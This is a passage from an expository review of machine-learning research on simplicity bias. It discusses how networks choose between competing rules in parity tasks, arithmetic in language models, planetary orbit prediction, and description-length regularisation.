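Whether more data helps depends on which rule still works outside the training set. In the first experiment more data helped, because a network that uses the digit still works when the colours change. In the second it hurt, because the network switched from using the digit to using edge patterns that are uninformative in pictures from a new group. If only the medium rule in the worked example holds elsewhere, the best training sets have between 3,600 and 38,900 examples.

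The compression account also gives a condition for the 7-slab data, though nobody seems to have checked it. The linear cue is uninformative for 10% of examples, and each of those labels takes one bit to encode. Shah and colleagues report 40,000 examples for this dataset, so a perfect rule would save 4,000 bits over the linear cue. The account therefore fits their result only if a 7-slab cue takes at least 4,000 more bits to describe than the linear one. This is plausible, because once the linear cue has been learned, only about 4,000 examples are left from which to learn the slabs.

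### Several weak parities against an exact one

Parity cues allow a stricter comparison with program length. *Sometimes less is more* trains a three-layer MLP and a small transformer on inputs divided into blocks of bits. In each block, the parity of half the bits is a cue that agrees with the label at a chosen rate.

With two cues, the results resemble those of Marty and colleagues. One cue had an 8-bit block and agreed with the label 85% of the time, while the other varied in length and accuracy. With 80,000 or more examples, both kinds of network used the better cue in every case.

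A harder test offers both an ensemble of weak cues and an exact rule. Five weak cues each agree with the label 60% of the time, and a sixth cue always agrees. A majority vote of the five weak cues is right 68% of the time if their errors are independent. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted almost the whole training set, but they struggled to use the exact cue when its block had ten or more bits and the weak cues' blocks had four or six, so they must have memorised many labels.

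A preference for shorter programs would have favored the exact rule over the vote. Specifying the exact rule takes about 8 bits, to choose five relevant bits out of ten, while specifying the vote takes about 13, to choose two bits out of four in each of five weak blocks. The exact rule was also more accurate, yet the networks missed it. In this test, the outcome depended on how easily gradient descent could learn each rule.

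Easier distractors did less harm. When the weak blocks had two bits, so that each weak cue was a single input, both networks could use an exact cue of up to 12 bits. If the easiest cue always prevented the networks from learning the others, we would expect easier distractors to do more harm. Longer weak blocks may do more harm because they also add irrelevant inputs, which make the search harder.

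Unlimited fresh examples improved the MLP throughout but often made the transformer worse. This was because the transformer trained too slowly to fit the data at all, which was not the cause in the experiment with edge patterns. The transformer was also slow to learn a single 18-bit parity. After 10,000 steps on 80,000 examples, it was still at chance even on the training set, but after 100,000 steps it reached perfect accuracy.

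With randomly wrong labels, the transformer was more likely to find the parity and the MLP more likely to memorise the errors. But the MLP did better on long cues, especially with more data. The study attributes this difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, its transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and, unlike the MLP, used weight decay and dropout. Both discourage memorisation, so they could explain part of the transformer's tolerance to noise.

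### When noise makes the simpler rule fit better

Errors in the inputs can favour a simpler rule even for a learner with no bias. Suppose the true rule is "yes only if all four inputs are 1", and each input then has a 20% chance of flipping. If the learner sees four ones, the chance that the original inputs were all ones is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so "no" is the better guess even then. Always answering "no" is wrong on 6.3% of the noisy examples, while the true rule is wrong on 7.4%.

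In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data with such flips and tested them on clean inputs. For parity, and for majority votes of an odd number of inputs, the true rule is also the best guess on noisy inputs. Transformers often learned these rules, and more reliably than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time.

Random rules of five to eight inputs gave a different result. In 3,200 such cases, the best predictor for the noisy data was usually less sensitive than the true rule, and never more sensitive. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally failed on clean inputs. In most of these cases, the failure isn't evidence of a simplicity bias, because the simpler function fit the training data better than the true rule did.

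Peters and colleagues therefore built a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on the noisy data. Transformers learned something close to the less sensitive rule, while LSTMs memorised examples. Adding a loss term that rewards sensitivity let transformers learn the true rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. This is better evidence that the bias itself can determine which of two rules is learned, but it comes from a single constructed function.

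### Tasks that suit sharper functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for ordinary tasks where the preference for simple functions does harm. They replaced the ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to lower the error on held-out examples. They measured the trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

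The learned curves brought little improvement in classifying digits, clothes, house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. A search that started from a ReLU ended close to the GELU, a smoothed ReLU that many modern networks already use. When the network instead had to predict the class number of the same pictures as a quantity, learned curves clearly helped, and more complex functions were more accurate.

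Tables of real-world data often contain abrupt changes, for example between one day of the week and the next. On 16 such datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned curves matched the trees. Applying a separate learned curve to each input worked best and produced sharp boundaries like the trees' own. But the best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some it was low enough for ReLU networks to do quite well.

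On modular addition, learned activation curves made networks generalise about ten times faster and nearly eliminated the delay seen in grokking. The curves resembled sine waves, which suits a task that networks can solve with rotations. A single curve learned on 22 algorithmic tasks together scored 61.5% on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU. However, some networks with learned curves later lost accuracy on new examples, while none of the ReLU networks that had generalised did.

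Complexity explains only part of these gains. The outer loop also fits the activation curve to the task, an advantage the ReLU lacks, and on the house-number images, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy depending on the curve. But a simpler experiment on the tabular data agrees with the main results. Teney and colleagues tuned only the steepness of the nonlinearity in tanh networks, and these networks also did better than ReLU networks.

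They also used learned curves to change which of two cues a network relies on. Each training picture combined a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both predicted the class. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. A curve chosen to do well on the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

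## Whether trained transformers hold many heuristics or one rule

In the digit-and-photograph experiments, researchers built the competing rules into the training data. Nobody does this for a large language model, so researchers must examine the trained network or test it on new tasks to find out which rules it uses.

The infinite-width theorems don't establish whether a trained transformer holds many heuristics or one rule. They imply an ensemble-like solution if the features stay fixed, training adds no penalty, and training continues until the network fits every example. Large language models usually break all three conditions. Their features change, developers typically train them with weight decay and an adaptive optimiser, and training stops long before they fit all their text. Evidence that a language model combines many weak features therefore has to come from studying the model itself.

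### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models (two sizes of Llama3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that are single tokens, which for Llama3-8B means 0 to 1,000. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

The important components were identified by replacing each one's activation with its value on a different prompt and measuring how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network build up the answer. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were important only for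 that operation.

Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when, say, an operand is even. Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of such heuristics by looking at the neurons' activity across all pairs of operands. They then assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the heuristic covers. This sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Since the list came from the neurons themselves, the high percentage is less informative than what happened when they removed neurons:

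- Switching off every neuron of one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that the heuristic covers. Other prompts suffered less.
- Switching off neurons from several heuristics that cover a given prompt did far more damage than switching off as many neurons from heuristics that don't cover it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

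A made-up example shows how such neurons can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, another raises every even answer, and a third raises every answer that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 gain from all three. If a fourth neuron raises every answer from 140 to 160, 158 has the highest total.

This fits the definition of an ensemble-like predictor, but it differs from the mixture Hebbar described. Training shaped these features, and a small minority of neurons contributes most of the result, whereas minimum-norm fitting of random features gives some weight to almost every feature.

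Many heuristics and a single rule are also not sharply distinct, because a collection of heuristics with enough accurate ranges and remainders would be an exact algorithm. The modular-addition transformer, too, sums several partial results. The language models differ in that their parts are imprecise. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that stay inactive on some prompts where they should activate. When the researchers compared 50 prompts the model answered wrongly with 50 it answered correctly, the wrongly answered prompts had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

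The heuristics also developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues followed them in Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest saved version that did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. Neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each stage. They found no sign of one mechanism replacing another, as happens in grokking, although they could have missed a switch before step 23,000.

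Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read one digit at a time might work differently, because the usual column-by-column addition requires separate digits. The results also don't show how a model calculates when it can write out intermediate steps.

### Planetary orbits

Another way to look for a general rule is to test whether a trained model can produce something new that follows from the rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

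They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. The model predicted forces poorly even for our own solar system, where it had been trained on the right answer for 1% of the points. After fine-tuning the model on 10,000 systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best describes the predicted forces. It returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not contain the distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

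They conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics. One objection is that the model may be unable to infer a planet's mass from its positions, because the mass hardly affects the path, and the force can't be calculated without it. That would explain errors in the size of the force but not why the distance is missing from some of the formulas. Another objection is that a model can predict orbits with a short rule that does not involve force. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and fitting an ellipse to the past positions is enough to extend the curve.

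In experiments with the board game Othello, they trained several kinds of network to predict the next move and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. Training on next moves does little to make a network distinguish two boards with the same legal moves, so the network may learn only as much of the board's true state as predicting moves requires.

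In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion symbols, the best linear readout (a weighted sum of internal activations) explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, so the model couldn't calculate distances accurately.

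Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits and made three changes:

1. They entered coordinates as continuous numbers. This removed the need to learn a map, but small errors now built up as the model extended its own predictions, and planets flew off or fell into the sun.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the predictions stable. With 100 past positions available, linear readouts recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9).
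3. They cut the input to the last two positions. The force readout rose to about 0.999, while the readout for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The shorter input therefore turned an ellipse-fitting model into one that represents forces. But it also made the predictions less accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would favour the longer input, and therefore Kepler's rule.

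The evidence that the second model learned Newton's law is weaker than the readout of 0.999 suggests. For a short time step h, the acceleration a at time t satisfies

a(t) ≈ [r(t + h) − 2r(t) + r(t − h)] / h²,

where r is now the planet's position. Acceleration is thus close to a weighted sum of three successive positions. A network that predicts the third accurately from the other two already has nearly everything a linear readout needs to recover the force. The sun's pull also had the same strength in every system, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning and formula search, so it remains unknown whether their model would pass the test that the earlier one failed.

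### Rewarding short descriptions

If ordinary training doesn't favour the most compact rule, one could reward compactness by training the network to minimise description length, the number of bits needed to encode both the network and the data.

The usual penalties on large weights are a poor substitute. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) show this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, using strings of n a's followed by n b's. A network has to count to predict when such a string ends. They trained small LSTMs with 3,360 combinations of settings, including L1 and L2 penalties. The longest training string had n = 21, and the best network was right up to n = 72 but failed from 73 on because its counter was slightly inaccurate.

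They also built an exact LSTM of the same size by hand. It fits the training data about equally well, but it uses weights as large as 254 to keep its gates fully open or closed. Its sum of squared weights is almost 900 times that of the best trained network, so its L2 penalty is far higher. Its description-length score is lower, however, at about 3,900 compared with 5,900 for the trained network. The encoding stores each weight as a fraction, so even a large whole number takes relatively few bits. By an original calculation, a weight of 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57.

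This qualifies the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, because weight decay works against an exact rule that needs large weights, as this counter does.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether training would at least keep an exact solution. They started with networks that each solved one of six artificial languages, then altered them with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks. When the objective was description length, the networks stayed the same or became shorter, and their test loss stayed within about 2% of the best possible value. With an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, the networks moved away from the exact solution, in the worst case to a test loss 39% above the optimum. Gradient descent with these ordinary objectives also moved away from it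 on the three languages where gradient descent could be used. In a finite sample, some strings are more common than they should be by chance, and a slightly wrong network can fit those chance frequencies better than the true rule does.

Keeping a compact solution is easier than finding one, but Lan, Geyer and colleagues found some from random starting networks in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). Their genetic algorithm evolved 125,000 small networks for up to 25,000 generations and found provably exact solutions for five languages and for addition, using no more than 500 examples each. It did not find an exact network for properly nested round and square brackets, which requires remembering the order of the open brackets. The search would be far too slow for large networks, and gradient descent can't replace it because the number of bits needed to write a weight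 as a fraction does not change smoothly with the weight's value.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, devised a smooth objective for transformers that rewards weights for clustering around a few shared values. They prove that an objective of this kind can approach the shortest possible description as the transformer's resources grow. They tested theirs on the parity of a sequence of zeros and ones, comparing random starting weights with an exact solution they had translated from a program into weights.

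| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Exact solution | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

By the objective's measure, the exact solution is about 3,200 times shorter, but gradient descent from a random start does not reach it. In a simpler test, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the shared values merging early on into a single broad cluster. So training can fail to find a short rule even when the objective explicitly favours it.

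### What separates the two groups of cases

The small transformer that learned modular addition trained only on that task and saw the same sums thousands of times. For Llama3-8B, the half a million or so additions with numbers and results up to 1,000 are a tiny part of a huge collection of text that seldom repeats. The models also differ enormously in size. No experiment here varies these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

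In at least one case, the training data alone can determine whether a transformer learns an exact rule or a heuristic. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the task of deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a graph. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this exactly if no connected points are more than 3ᴸ links apart, which is nine for two layers. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the exact algorithm. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has, because it cannot solve them exactly. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the training set was restricted to graphs within the limit.

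The kind of training examples also matters. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into readable programs, points out that a network learning to accept or reject strings needs negative examples that cover every way of breaking the rule. Otherwise the network can get the training labels right by checking only part of the rule.

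Ordinary arithmetic probably encourages heuristics because each one is useful by itself. Guessing among 1,001 equally likely answers gives a loss of about 10 bits. Narrowing the answer to a range of 31 numbers reduces the loss to about 5 bits, and knowing that the answer is also even reduces it to about 4. Gradient descent can therefore add heuristics one at a time, much as it can learn a target function by building on its simpler terms. Models trained on text also have other reasons to represent the size of a number, since text includes dates and prices, whereas the modular-addition networks had only the sums to learn from.

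Part of the difference also comes from how researchers test for a rule. They tested models of modular addition on cells held out from the same finite table, but tested models of parity and the counting task on sequences longer than any in training. The best LSTM would have been judged exact if the test had stopped at n = 72. Similarly, the orbit model passed every test of predicting positions and failed only when tested on forces.
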